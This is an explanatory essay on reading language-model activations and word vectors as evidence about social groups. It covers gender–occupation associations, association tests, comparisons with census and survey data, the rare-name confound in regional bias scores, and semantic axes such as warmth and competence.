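# Reading language models' internal activations as evidence about social groups

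## What activations are, and what they could be evidence of

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. As the network processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone with access to its inner workings can record. Researchers have used these recordings to study what models associate with women, Muslims, nurses or Democrats. Recording activations is easier than working out what they are evidence of.

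A model's activations for "nurse" may lie nearer to those for "woman" than to those for "man", and results of this sort are common. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four openly available models, calling someone a nurse moved the activations for that person's first name towards the female side. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a similar lean in models that take pictures as well as text, even when the picture hid the nurse's face.

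The lean may come from the fact that most nurses are women. It could also come from the texts, which may mention female nurses more often than male ones, in a proportion that need not match the real one. The people who wrote the texts may think of nursing as women's work, and so may the wider public, most of whom wrote none of the texts. The lean may also come partly from post-training, the later stage in which a company turns a text predictor into an assistant.

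These possibilities are easy to confuse. An and colleagues give nursing as 90.9% female, which looks like a labour statistic but is the share of women among the nurses in a collection of online biographies. The possibilities can also differ in practice, as when a model's stories match neither the workforce nor the gender counts in its fine-tuning text. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 jobs without telling it their gender. The model made the worker a woman more often than US labour statistics would suggest, except in the most male-dominated jobs. Yet the text used to fine-tune it mostly presented people in those jobs as men.

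### Claims about the model, the text, a population and the world

A claim about the model concerns only the network. Researchers can show that the activations for "nurse" lie towards "woman" just by recording them. To support the stronger claim that the model relies on this when it produces a pronoun, they need to change the activations and measure how the output changes.

Researchers can check a claim about a model's training text by counting, if the text is public. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this in *How far can bias go?* for Dolma, the three-trillion-token collection used to train an earlier OLMo model. They drew 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted how often gendered words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Most companies do not publish their training text, so for most models such claims remain inferences.

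A claim about the world is about the nurses themselves, and official statistics can settle it. A population claim is about what a set of people believe or feel, so it must specify both the attitude and the set of people, such as the writers of the training text or the adults of a country. People who know that most nurses are women may regret it or may never have thought about it, but they could all write the same sentence about a nurse and her patient. An association in a model therefore doesn't show whether people approve of a fact or only know it, even if the association matches the training text perfectly.

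Many researchers would like to find what social psychologists call a "social representation", an understanding of a topic that a community builds up and passes on through conversation and the media, and that gives its members a common way to talk about it. Serge Moscovici introduced the idea in a 1961 study of how psychoanalysis entered French public life. Unlike an opinion, a social representation can't be held by one person alone. In work on language models, "representation" has a separate technical meaning, a pattern in the model's numbers that stands for something, and the shared word does not prove that the two are connected.

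Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, cite work in psychology suggesting that people's quick, automatic associations reflect beliefs aggregated across a society, while their stated attitudes are more their own. They note that a language model has only aggregated data to learn from. But an association found in aggregated data is not necessarily widely shared. If half of writers link nursing firmly with women and the other half do not link them at all, the average may look the same as if everyone linked them mildly.

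### From words to activations

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before a language model processes it. "Nurse" is usually one token, while a rare surname may be several. A simple way to represent a word numerically is a word vector, a fixed list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it, so the word has the same vector in every sentence. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, starts with a fixed list for each token and then revises it.

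The revision happens in layers. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models An and colleagues studied, has 32. In each layer, a set of attention heads brings information from other tokens to the current one, and a second block of computation works on each token separately. Both add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, which each later layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

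An activation therefore belongs to a particular token, in a particular text, at a particular layer. In "my sister is a nurse" and "my brother is a nurse", the last word starts from the same list of numbers, but by the middle layers the lists differ because attention has added information from "sister" or "brother". In most current models, information flows only from left to right, so the pronoun in "the nurse trimmed his beard" can't affect the activation at "nurse", only activations from "his" onward. An and colleagues used this in a test whose prompt gave a name, then an occupation, then the name again, and compared the activations at the two occurrences of the name.

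The choice of layer can also change the result, so a researcher who reads only the middle layers may describe a model differently from one who reads only the last. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, the female lean for nurses and makeup artists rose to between 50 and 80% on a normalised scale about three quarters of the way through the network, then weakened but lasted to the end. Other activations leaned female by 25 to 40% midway, but that lean then collapsed, and several ended up leaning male.

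### Similarity, direction and a hypothesis

To say that one activation lies "towards" another, researchers treat each list of numbers as an arrow from the origin and measure the angle between arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the arrow a. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. The result doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths, so doubling every number in a list doesn't change it.

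Take made-up activations with only two entries: woman = (3, 4), man = (4, 3) and nurse = (5, 12). Their lengths are 5, 5 and 13. The cosine of nurse and woman is (15 + 48) / 65, or 0.97; that of nurse and man is (20 + 36) / 65, or 0.86. "Nurse" is close to both, as one would expect of three words for people, and somewhat closer to "woman".

Subtracting the arrow for "man" from the arrow for "woman" makes the comparison sharper, because it removes what the two words have in common. The result, (−1, 1), is a direction along which gender varies. The cosine of "nurse" with this direction is 7 / (13 × 1.41), or 0.38, and "carpenter" at (12, 5) would score −0.38. Such values are unremarkable in two dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine of two random directions is typically between −0.02 and 0.02, so 0.38 would be very large. But real activations are not spread at random,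 so researchers need control words to know what counts as large.

A single pair of words gives a poor gender direction, because "woman" and "man" differ in more than gender. An and colleagues used nine pairs, averaged the activations for each word over 6,000 sentences, and took the direction along which the words within the pairs differed most. They then used only a first name's position along that direction to guess whether it was usually a woman's or a man's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the guesses were right 75.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% using the full activation and 47% using a random direction, so nearly all the information about gender that this test could find in the names lay along one direction.

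The idea that models generally encode concepts as directions is a hypothesis, usually called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which several models arrange the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well enough to be useful. The weak form has plenty of support, but it is hard to refute because no number of failures to find linear features would show that none exist.

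More practically for research on social groups, Lee and colleagues warn in their survey that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data. One of their examples is gender, which in one study is the difference between "king" and "queen" and in another is how a model handles a sentence that begins with someone asking the nurse a question. The first is close to grammar and the second to stereotype, so a direction found for one may not work for the other.

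### Why anyone looks inside

Companies train their assistants to give acceptable answers about social groups, so asking a model directly, though simpler than reading its activations, may reveal little about its associations. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. When a question gave too little information to decide between two people, its answer pointed this out 98% of the time. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words under time pressure and psychologists infer associations from their speed. A model has no comparable reaction time, so they instead prompted it to write one of two group words after each item on a list.

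In one reply, GPT-4 assigned "boy" or "girl" to fourteen school subjects. Five of the seven subjects it gave to girls were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were sciences or mathematics. The score is the sum of these two shares minus one, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. With "black" and "white" and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT-4 scored 1. Across eight models, the test found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used such a test on seven newer models, and all of them linked Straattaal, a variety of Dutch, with the names of people from migrant backgrounds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 were among those with the strongest effects.

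This is a good reason to distrust direct answers but a weaker reason to trust activations, because the word test also measures outputs. Bai and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's internals, so they compared its word-test scores with associations in OpenAI's separate text-embedding models, the nearest substitute they had. The two correlated at 0.36 across single prompts and 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype, and the word test better predicted discriminatory choices in a later task. Results from indirect tests also depend on how the model is run. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering cut such bias by up to 91% in some settings, but *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found no significant reduction in ten models.

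Besides the answer and the activations, researchers can study the reasoning text that many recent models generate before they reply. Lee and Lai (2025) measured the length of this text in tokens in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They ran ten tests on five models. Each prompt listed names for men and women and words for career and family, then instructed the model always to sort men under career and women under family, or the reverse, and gave it one name to sort. Lai (2026) says in *When AI Hesitates* that more tokens mean more effort.

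Four of the models generally used more tokens when the instruction went against the stereotype; OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on most of the race and gender tests, and often mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name in its reasoning. All five models also used more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words than to pair flowers with pleasant words. The measure therefore picks up familiar associations of any kind, whether or not they are prejudices.

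The token count is disputable evidence of how a model works. Biswas (2025), in *Position*, argues that treating these tokens as a record of thought is a dangerous mistake. The count can be used even if the text is not a faithful record, but interpreting it as effort still depends on the comparison with people, and Lee and Lai found that the content of the reasoning did not readily explain the difference in length. The human side of the comparison is also unsettled. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used ...*, describes an analysis of 109,000 sessions in which people's scores depended more on a deliberate effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations.

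Activations avoid some of these difficulties, since they are the computation itself and the model does not have to put anything into words. But a measure based on activations can miss a bias that appears in the model's behaviour. An and colleagues gave models biographies with the name swapped and asked for the person's occupation, to see whether women's names made "nurse" a more likely answer. They also measured how strongly the name's position along the gender direction correlated with the probability of each job. Across 28 occupations, the internal measure correlated moderately with the biased behaviour, at 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. For "nurse", the behaviour was biased but the internal measure did not show this bias.

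## Word vectors compared with surveys and official statistics

Word vectors were the first models whose associations researchers checked against surveys and census figures. One advantage they have over the activations of a large model is that a researcher can train them on chosen text alone and so know where every association came from. Vectors trained on books of the 1910s contain nothing from later decades or from a company's post-training. The difficulty is in drawing conclusions from the text about the people who wrote it, the people who read it or the public at large.

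### From neighbouring words to vectors

Word vectors are trained on which words occur near each other. In a small collection of text, for example, "nurse" might occur near "hospital" 8 times, near "she" 6 times and near "he" once. For "surgeon" the counts might be 8, 1 and 6, and for "mother" 1, 9 and 2. If each word's counts form a vector, the cosine similarity is 0.69 between "nurse" and "mother" and 0.31 between "surgeon" and "mother". "Nurse" and "mother" have similar vectors because "she" often appears near both, even if the two words never appear in the same sentence.

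A full table of this kind has a column for every possible context, so training algorithms compress each row into a vector of a few hundred numbers, often 300. Word2vec, the most widely used algorithm, learns these vectors without building the table. It gives every word a random vector, then moves through the text, adjusting each word's vector to better predict the words nearby. Words with the same neighbours end up with similar vectors. GloVe, another common algorithm, fits the vectors directly to the counts. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) describe the result as a series of nudges. Each context "banker" shares with a word like "affluent" moves "banker" a little towards the rich end of the space, and each context "nanny" shares with "needy" or "destitute" moves "nanny" towards the poor end.

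Neither algorithm accounts for what a sentence asserts. Someone who complains that people assume every nurse is a woman writes "nurse" near "woman", just as someone who makes that assumption does.

### The association test

Many researchers score bias in word vectors with a test from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017. Their word embedding association test copies the Implicit Association Test, with cosine similarity in place of reaction time. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as European American and African American names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets an association score, which is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

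s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size then compares the two sets of target words:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

Suppose X contains two names with scores of 0.30 and 0.20, and Y contains two names with scores of −0.10 and 0.00. The means are 0.25 and −0.05, so they differ by 0.30. Dividing this difference by the sample standard deviation of the four scores, 0.183, gives an effect size of about 1.64.

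If all four scores were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.64, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A large effect size therefore means that the two sets of names hardly overlap in their scores, not that either set has a strong tie to pleasant or unpleasant words. When the sets are equal in size, the effect size stays below 2 however far apart their scores are.

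Caliskan and colleagues found that word vectors trained on web text contain the associations that psychologists know from the Implicit Association Test. European American names were nearer to pleasant words than African American names were, and men's names were nearer to career words than women's names were. For flowers and insects, the effect size was 1.50, close to the 1.35 that psychologists had measured in an experiment with 32 people. This closeness shows less than it might seem to, because the human figure is a difference in reaction times divided by the spread of those times, while the vector figure is a difference in cosines divided by the spread among a few dozen words. Dividing by the spread also removes information about how large each association was to begin with, which is a problem when comparing topics. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) therefore omitted this step when they compared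 95 topics in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*.

### Occupations and the census

Occupations make a good first check because the census records how many women work in each. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues used word vectors from Google News, from American books and other writing (with separate vectors for each decade of the twentieth century), and from 1.8 million *New York Times* articles published between 1988 and 2005. They averaged the vectors of words for women, such as "she" and "female", did the same for men, and measured how much closer each occupation's vector was to one average than to the other. They used straight-line distance, but cosine similarity gave almost the same results.

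In the Google News vectors, this measure had an r² of 0.499 with the difference between the percentages of women and men in each occupation in 2015, meaning that a straight line fitted to those differences accounted for about half the variation in the measure. The line also passed close to zero, so occupations with about as many women as men were about equally close to the two sets of words.

The match was weaker in the older texts, with an r² of at least 0.123 in each decade from 1910 to 1990. In every decade, even an occupation split evenly between men and women lay nearer to the words for men. But the relation between the scores and the share of women changed little over time. A single line fitted to all decades had an r² of 0.236, compared with 0.298 when each decade had its own intercept. A given score therefore stood for roughly the same share of women in 1920 as in 1980.

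The method worked best for women, whom English marks with their own pronouns, and agreement was much worse for ethnic groups. Garg and colleagues represented each ethnic group by twenty common surnames, and the r² with census figures was 0.279 for Hispanic and 0.065 for Asian Americans. They could not include Black Americans, the group at the centre of most American research on prejudice, because Black and white Americans share too many surnames.

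To test whether the vectors also carried stereotypes, the researchers compared them with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The ratings predicted the vectors better than the census did, with an r² of 0.655 against 0.452 for the same occupations. The researchers then removed from both the vectors and the ratings whatever the census figures could predict, and the remainders correlated at 0.811. This means that when an occupation's vector was more female than the census figures predicted, its rating usually was too.

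This is the study's best evidence for a claim about a population, but part of the agreement between the vectors and the raters may arise because the census figures imperfectly measured the workforce that the news articles described. The figures came from a single year, while the articles covered many, and the researchers had to fit census categories to single words, so that chemical and electrical engineers both became "engineer". If the vectors and the raters both matched the real workforce more closely than these figures did, they would differ from the figures in similar ways even without a shared stereotype. The test also requires living raters, so researchers cannot repeat it for a period such as 1920.

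There is also a tension in using agreement with the census to show that the method works and then using disagreement to reveal stereotypes. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (2025) points out that agreement with outside facts cannot validate a measure when the researcher expects the text to differ from those facts. Some studies of news coverage are in this position because they claim that newspapers portray minorities in ways that official figures contradict.

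Associations in news text can also change because of events. In the *New York Times*, words for Islam were closer to words for terrorism than words for Christianity were throughout the period, and the gap widened after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after September 11, 2001. Garg and colleagues treat this as a change in attitudes, but reporting on the attacks would bring words for Islam and terrorism closer together even if neither reporters nor readers had changed their minds about Muslims.

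### Which beliefs the vectors match

Researchers can use surveys to ask people about an association directly. Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, to rate 59 things from 0 to 100 on scales of class, gender and race. The things included occupations, foods, sports, music and first names. For example, respondents rated a steak on a scale between very working class and very upper class.

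They built semantic axes from the word vectors, a method that *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) has since applied to large language models. They subtracted the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich", did the same with many other pairs of opposites, and averaged the differences to get one direction for affluence. The class score of "steak" is the cosine between its vector and that direction. Pairing the words differently or using 10 pairs instead of 40 made little difference.

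The correlations between the vectors and the average ratings depended on both the scale and the text:

| Training text | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 2000–2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The word vectors matched the survey consistently well for gender and moderately well for class, but the match for race ranged from poor to good. One reason is that the race axis relies on "black" and "white", which are also colours. The researchers had also converted the books to lower case, which left five pairs of words for race instead of seven. For these reasons, they gave up on tracing racial associations through the century. They could make that decision only because they had found the problem by comparing the vectors with a survey.

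A 1958 study provided a historical test of the method. In it, 30 college students rated common words on 20 scales, such as good–bad and hard–soft. Across 349 words, the vectors from 1950s books correlated positively with the students' ratings on every scale, and above 0.60 on six of them. The correlations tended to be weaker on scales such as rounded–angular, where the students had rated most words near the middle and the ratings therefore varied little.

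Word vectors that closely match people's ratings may still not reflect actual social conditions. Kozlowski and colleagues found that word vectors trained on twentieth-century books associated affluence with femininity, although men earned and owned more. In the first decade of the century, the nouns nearest the affluent end of the axis included "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", all strongly feminine. The researchers suggest that wealthy families displayed their money through the women's clothes and ornaments. Someone who used the axis to infer who had more money would wrongly conclude that women did.

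Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked why the agreement varies so much. They had 247 people rate identities such as "thug", "senator" and "nurse" on 17 scales, with 15 people rating each identity. The scales covered age, gender and race; whether such people are good, powerful or active; and how strongly the word brings to mind institutions such as medicine or the family. They compared these ratings, and three older sets, with twelve public collections of word vectors. They tried several lists of words to define each scale and several published methods of placing a word on it.

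Across all these combinations the average correlation was 0.32. A poor choice of vectors could lower it by as much as 0.35, and a poor list of words for gender by about 0.5. The formula for placing a word hardly mattered. The correlation varied most with the belief being measured. The vectors captured gender and associations with medicine and the family well, but age and the racial scales poorly.

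Most of this pattern follows from how widely people's average ratings varied on each scale, which correlated at 0.91 with how well the vectors did. A correlation needs variation in both measures, and the 57 identities included "woman", "guy", "mother" and "son", which differ greatly in gender. Joseph and Morgan note that a list of identities strongly associated with race but only weakly with gender might reverse the ranking of the two scales. The high figures for gender therefore partly reflect which words researchers chose, and they don't justify reading beliefs about gender from text in general, let alone beliefs about race.

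Accuracy also varied across individual beliefs. When the survey clearly ranked one identity above another, the vectors ranked them the same way 74.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although this figure uses the best method for each scale, which the researchers chose using the survey answers. Accuracy was almost perfect for extreme beliefs, on which people also tend to agree, and lower for those near the middle of a scale. On the scale for how many people with a given identity are Black, the vectors ranked "thug" and "criminal" correctly against every other identity but did badly on "liberal", and the researchers could not explain why.

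Surveys are an uncertain measure of stereotypes. In 1933, 75% of the Princeton students in a well-known study called Black people lazy. In the 2000s 11% did, but participants in the later studies were reluctant to report any stereotype. Garg and colleagues used the same series of studies to check their vectors for Chinese surnames. The traits that students had assigned to Chinese people correlated only weakly with the vectors of the matching decade (r² = 0.146). The correlation was stronger for changes in the ratings between 1933 and 1969 (r² = 0.472), but that comparison rests on at most fifteen adjectives and on undergraduates at one university.

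### Automatic associations and stated attitudes

People may hesitate to state an attitude that still shows in their reaction times, and texts may match stated attitudes more closely than reaction times, or the reverse. Bhatia and Walasek compared word vectors from a very large collection of news articles with both measures. They used about 200,000 sessions from Project Implicit, which runs Implicit Association Tests online. The sessions covered 95 pairs of concepts, from dogs and cats to gay people and straight people. For each pair, they had the average reaction-time result and the average answers to 11 direct questions, such as which of the two the participant preferred.

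The word embedding association test predicted the average reaction-time results with an r² of 0.13. Bhatia and Walasek then tried a regression that predicts a word's pleasantness rating from the 300 numbers in its vector. They fitted it to 13,915 words that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. To compare "astrology" and "science", for example, they took the difference between the two predicted ratings. This method doubled the r² to 0.26.

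The same predictions matched answers to the direct questions less closely. The highest r², 0.13, was for a question about how the participants' culture regards the two concepts, and most questions about their own feelings had even lower values. Participants' stated preferences alone predicted the reaction-time results with an r² of 0.24, and adding the vectors raised this to 0.41. The match was closest for topics on which people feel cultural pressure to think a certain way.

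If these results hold, word vectors match what people believe their culture thinks more closely than what they say they feel themselves, roughly as one would expect of a social representation. But three quarters of the variation remains unexplained, and some predictions were in the wrong direction. The method predicted a preference for old people over young people, but participants leaned the other way. It also reversed the preference between Pepsi and Coke, perhaps because "coke" is also a drug and a fuel. It did far better on tests that had shown participants words (0.55) than on those that had shown pictures (0.12).

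Bhatia and Walasek split the participants at the median on ten demographic variables, and the predictions worked for both halves each time. This is a sign of robustness, as they say, but a single set of vectors cannot show where two groups differ, because it gives only one prediction per topic, whoever the participants are.

### How rare names can look like prejudice

To find differences between populations, researchers need separate vectors for each. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, trained vectors for 214 American metropolitan areas using 1.12 billion tweets. Most areas had too few tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so they trained one model on a sample from every area and then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each. They ran the word embedding association test on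 each area's vectors, using the same names and pleasant and unpleasant words as Caliskan and colleagues, and averaged five repetitions.

They compared each area's score with five measures of racial animus or division. Project Implicit provided the average reaction-time result and how much more warmly participants said they felt towards white than towards Black Americans. A national election survey of white respondents provided measures of racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action. The fifth measure was residential segregation. In the table below, a value of 0.23 means that an area one standard deviation higher on the word test is on average 0.23 standard deviations higher on the other measure.

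| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for Black share of residents | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (reaction times) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias (stated warmth) | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment (white respondents) | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
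| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five correlations were statistically significant both before and after the standard controls, which included poverty, education, population and region. A researcher with only the first two rows could easily have published them as proof that word vectors detect regional prejudice. In the other three rows, the tweets seemed to contain less bias where white residents expressed more racial resentment, the opposite of the expected relationship.

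Van Loon and colleagues trace the pattern to how often names occur. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word vectors tend to group common words with common words and rare words with rare ones, partly regardless of meaning. A rare name therefore ends up closer to the unpleasant words, even if nobody has written anything unpleasant about the people who bear it. Twitter users write Black names less often in areas where few Black people live, so the test shows more anti-Black bias in those areas. The Black share of the population is also related to many of the measures of animus, so the test results correlate with those measures indirectly. This would also explain the correlations with the wrong sign, since areas with few Black residents can have both higher implicit bias and lower racial resentment.

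None of the five relations remained significant once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones. They conclude that the test was a noisy measure of how rare the names were. The evidence for this is strongest for implicit bias, where the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient was no longer significant but stayed at −0.12, the same as with the standard controls.

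The same confound may affect historical comparisons. Van Loon and colleagues cite Garg and colleagues as an example of research that compares such scores across bodies of text. In American writing of the 1910s, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel", and by 1990 they included "passive", "sensitive" and "hearty". Garg and colleagues connect the change to immigration after 1965 and to the generation that followed. But immigration probably also made Asian surnames more common in print, and a name that becomes more common would become less associated with negative words anyway. Van Loon and colleagues did not test how much of the historical change this explains. The census results for women are less vulnerable to this confound, because words like "she" and "he" are all common and the comparison doesn't use pleasant or unpleasant words.

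### Readers and the public

Most of these studies compare a text with something outside it. Whether readers would notice the association is a separate question, and it is hard to test because nobody can read several hundred thousand articles and report an overall impression. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* addresses this problem with an experiment. It builds on research by Müller and colleagues, who in 2023 measured whether 697,913 German news articles linked ethnic and religious groups with fear or admiration.

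These associations are indirect. One sentence might mention an Italian actor, and another, in a different article, might praise an actor's admirable performance. Neither sentence calls Italians admirable, but the shared word "actor" links Italians to admiration. The experimenters assembled three sets of 347 such sentence pairs, one for admiration, one for fear and one neutral. They removed every mention of Italians from the original articles, inserted one set at a time and trained new vectors, a hundred times for each set. As intended, the typical score was highest for the admiration set, lowest for the fear set and in between for the neutral set, though closer to the admiration score.

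Then 1,937 German-speaking volunteers each read 50 of the sentences and rated how they portrayed Italians. The ratings mostly agreed with the vectors. The set of sentences people read explained about 20% of the variation in how positive they found the portrayal, 21% for admiration and 16% for fear. The researchers had planned for an effect of 2%. Contrary to one prediction, the admiration sentences did not make Italians seem any less frightening than the neutral sentences did. The original measure treated fear and admiration as opposite ends of a single scale, which may therefore be a poor choice.

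The experiment supports a claim about how readers understand the text, because the volunteers judged how Italians were portrayed and nobody asked what they themselves thought of Italians. Half the sentences in the fear set contained a word for fear and none in the neutral set did, so the volunteers may have responded to a generally frightening page as well as to the indirect link. The researchers had also found too few suitable fear sentences about Italians, so they took sentences about Spaniards and changed the nationality. They add that they tested only one group, that 83.5% of the volunteers had the highest German school-leaving certificate, and that the result shows the order of the three sets but not how large a difference in scores a reader would notice.

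A substitute for surveys would be most useful for the distant past, when people can no longer be surveyed. *Word Embeddings as Historical Public Opinion Proxies, 1854–1955* (conference paper, August 2026) offers one for attitudes to American presidents. Its author trained a separate word2vec model for each year on an archive of local newspapers, then placed each president's name on axes for approval and perceived power. The scores correlated strongly with presidential approval and with the use of executive orders. Average scores for each presidency fitted historians' accounts, and abrupt shifts in the scores coincided with the Civil War, the Spanish–American War, the Great Depression and the Second World War.

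These checks vary in strength. Regular approval polls began in the 1930s, so they cover at most the last two decades of the series. Executive orders record what presidents did, which newspapers would have reported whatever the public thought of it. Historians also draw on newspapers, so their accounts are only a partly independent check. Presidents are also easier to study than social groups because newspapers write about them constantly and by name.

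The paper acknowledges that its method cannot separate a change in public attitudes from a change in journalistic style. If editors in the 1890s began to describe presidents in warmer words while their readers' opinions stayed the same, the vectors would show a rise in approval. Kozlowski and colleagues face a similar problem with books, and limit their conclusions to a relatively elite "literary public" whose ideas about class may have differed from those of people who wrote little. Garg and colleagues warn that writing from 1910 may not fully reflect the popular attitudes of the time.

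## Where groups lie along scales of meaning inside language models

A large language model starts from the embedding matrix, a table with one fixed vector for each token. Researchers can treat this table much like a collection of word vectors, or they can run text through the model and record activations from a later layer. Either way, they can build a semantic axis, such as kind–cruel, and see where a word lies on it without training a classifier on examples labelled by group. Activations complicate this because they have geometric quirks that older word vectors mostly lack.

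### Placing a word on an axis

In a made-up example with two-entry vectors, "kind" is (3, 6), "cruel" is (1, 1), "gentle" is (5, 5) and "brutal" is (1, 2). "Kind" minus "cruel" is (2, 5) and "gentle" minus "brutal" is (4, 3), so the average difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives an axis of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). To project a word onto the axis, researchers multiply each entry in the word's vector by the matching entry in the axis and add the results. "Friend", at (2, 1), scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. "Thief", at (1, −2), scores −1.0, which is much nearer the cruel end.

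*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* applies this method to the embedding matrices of Google's Gemma 3 and other open models, using ten pairs of opposites for each axis. It compares the results with a survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. Across 28 axes and 301 words, correlations between model scores and average ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

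In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) moved from the embedding matrix to the hidden layers, using 360 words and 32 axes. They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B because preliminary tests showed clear structure at those depths. The weakest correlation with the ratings was above 0.3 and the strongest was above 0.8. The smaller model did slightly better than the larger one, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

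### Overlapping axes

When people rate something as soft, they also tend to rate it as kind. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that three dimensions capture much of the variation in such ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Both studies looked for the same pattern with principal components analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most. Three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance in the words' scores in the embedding matrices, and more than 70% in the hidden layers.

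The axes also overlapped. In the hidden layers, three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 axes in the small Llama model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with 9% if the axes had been at right angles. The first component matched evaluation in both the people and the models, but the others matched less closely. In Gemma's embeddings, the second component looked more like vibrancy than strength, with blank–colourful and bland–savoury as its main scales.

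This overlap affects what the models do. In the embedding study, moving the vector for a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. Such side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes in the smallest Gemma model. Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern when they steered activations in the hidden layers, with larger side effects when the angle between two axes was smaller. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much weaker in the 70B model.

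Suppose the made-up space also has a competence axis, (1, 0), whose cosine with the kindness axis is 0.6. Moving "friend" one unit along the kindness axis takes it from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8), which also raises its competence score from 2.0 to 2.6.

A model may represent a group as less competent because its training text describes the group as incompetent, or because the text describes the group as cruel or dangerous, which moves it towards the bad end of every evaluative axis. Researchers can check which explanation fits by scoring the group on several such axes and seeing whether its competence score is lower than its other scores would predict.

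*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* also tests removing the overlap entirely through whitening, a transformation that makes the main directions of a space uncorrelated. This lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. People's idea of competence seems to include some general approval, so an axis stripped of approval may not measure what people mean by the word.

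Correcting for the overlap between the axes can even reverse the result. Suppose that women's names differ from men's by (0.1, 0.8) on average. On the competence axis alone, women's names are ahead by 0.1. But reproducing the full difference from the two axes takes 1.0 of kindness and −0.5 of competence, because that much kindness alone would put women's names 0.6 ahead on competence. Both results are correct, since women's names lie slightly nearer "competent" than men's do, but much farther from it than their kindness would predict.

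### Warmth and competence

Kindness and competence matter here because of the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002. According to this theory, people first judge a group by its intentions (warmth) and its ability to act on them (competence). They admire groups they see as high on both and feel contempt for groups they see as low on both. Many stereotypes are mixed, and people envy groups they see as competent but cold and pity those they see as warm but incompetent.

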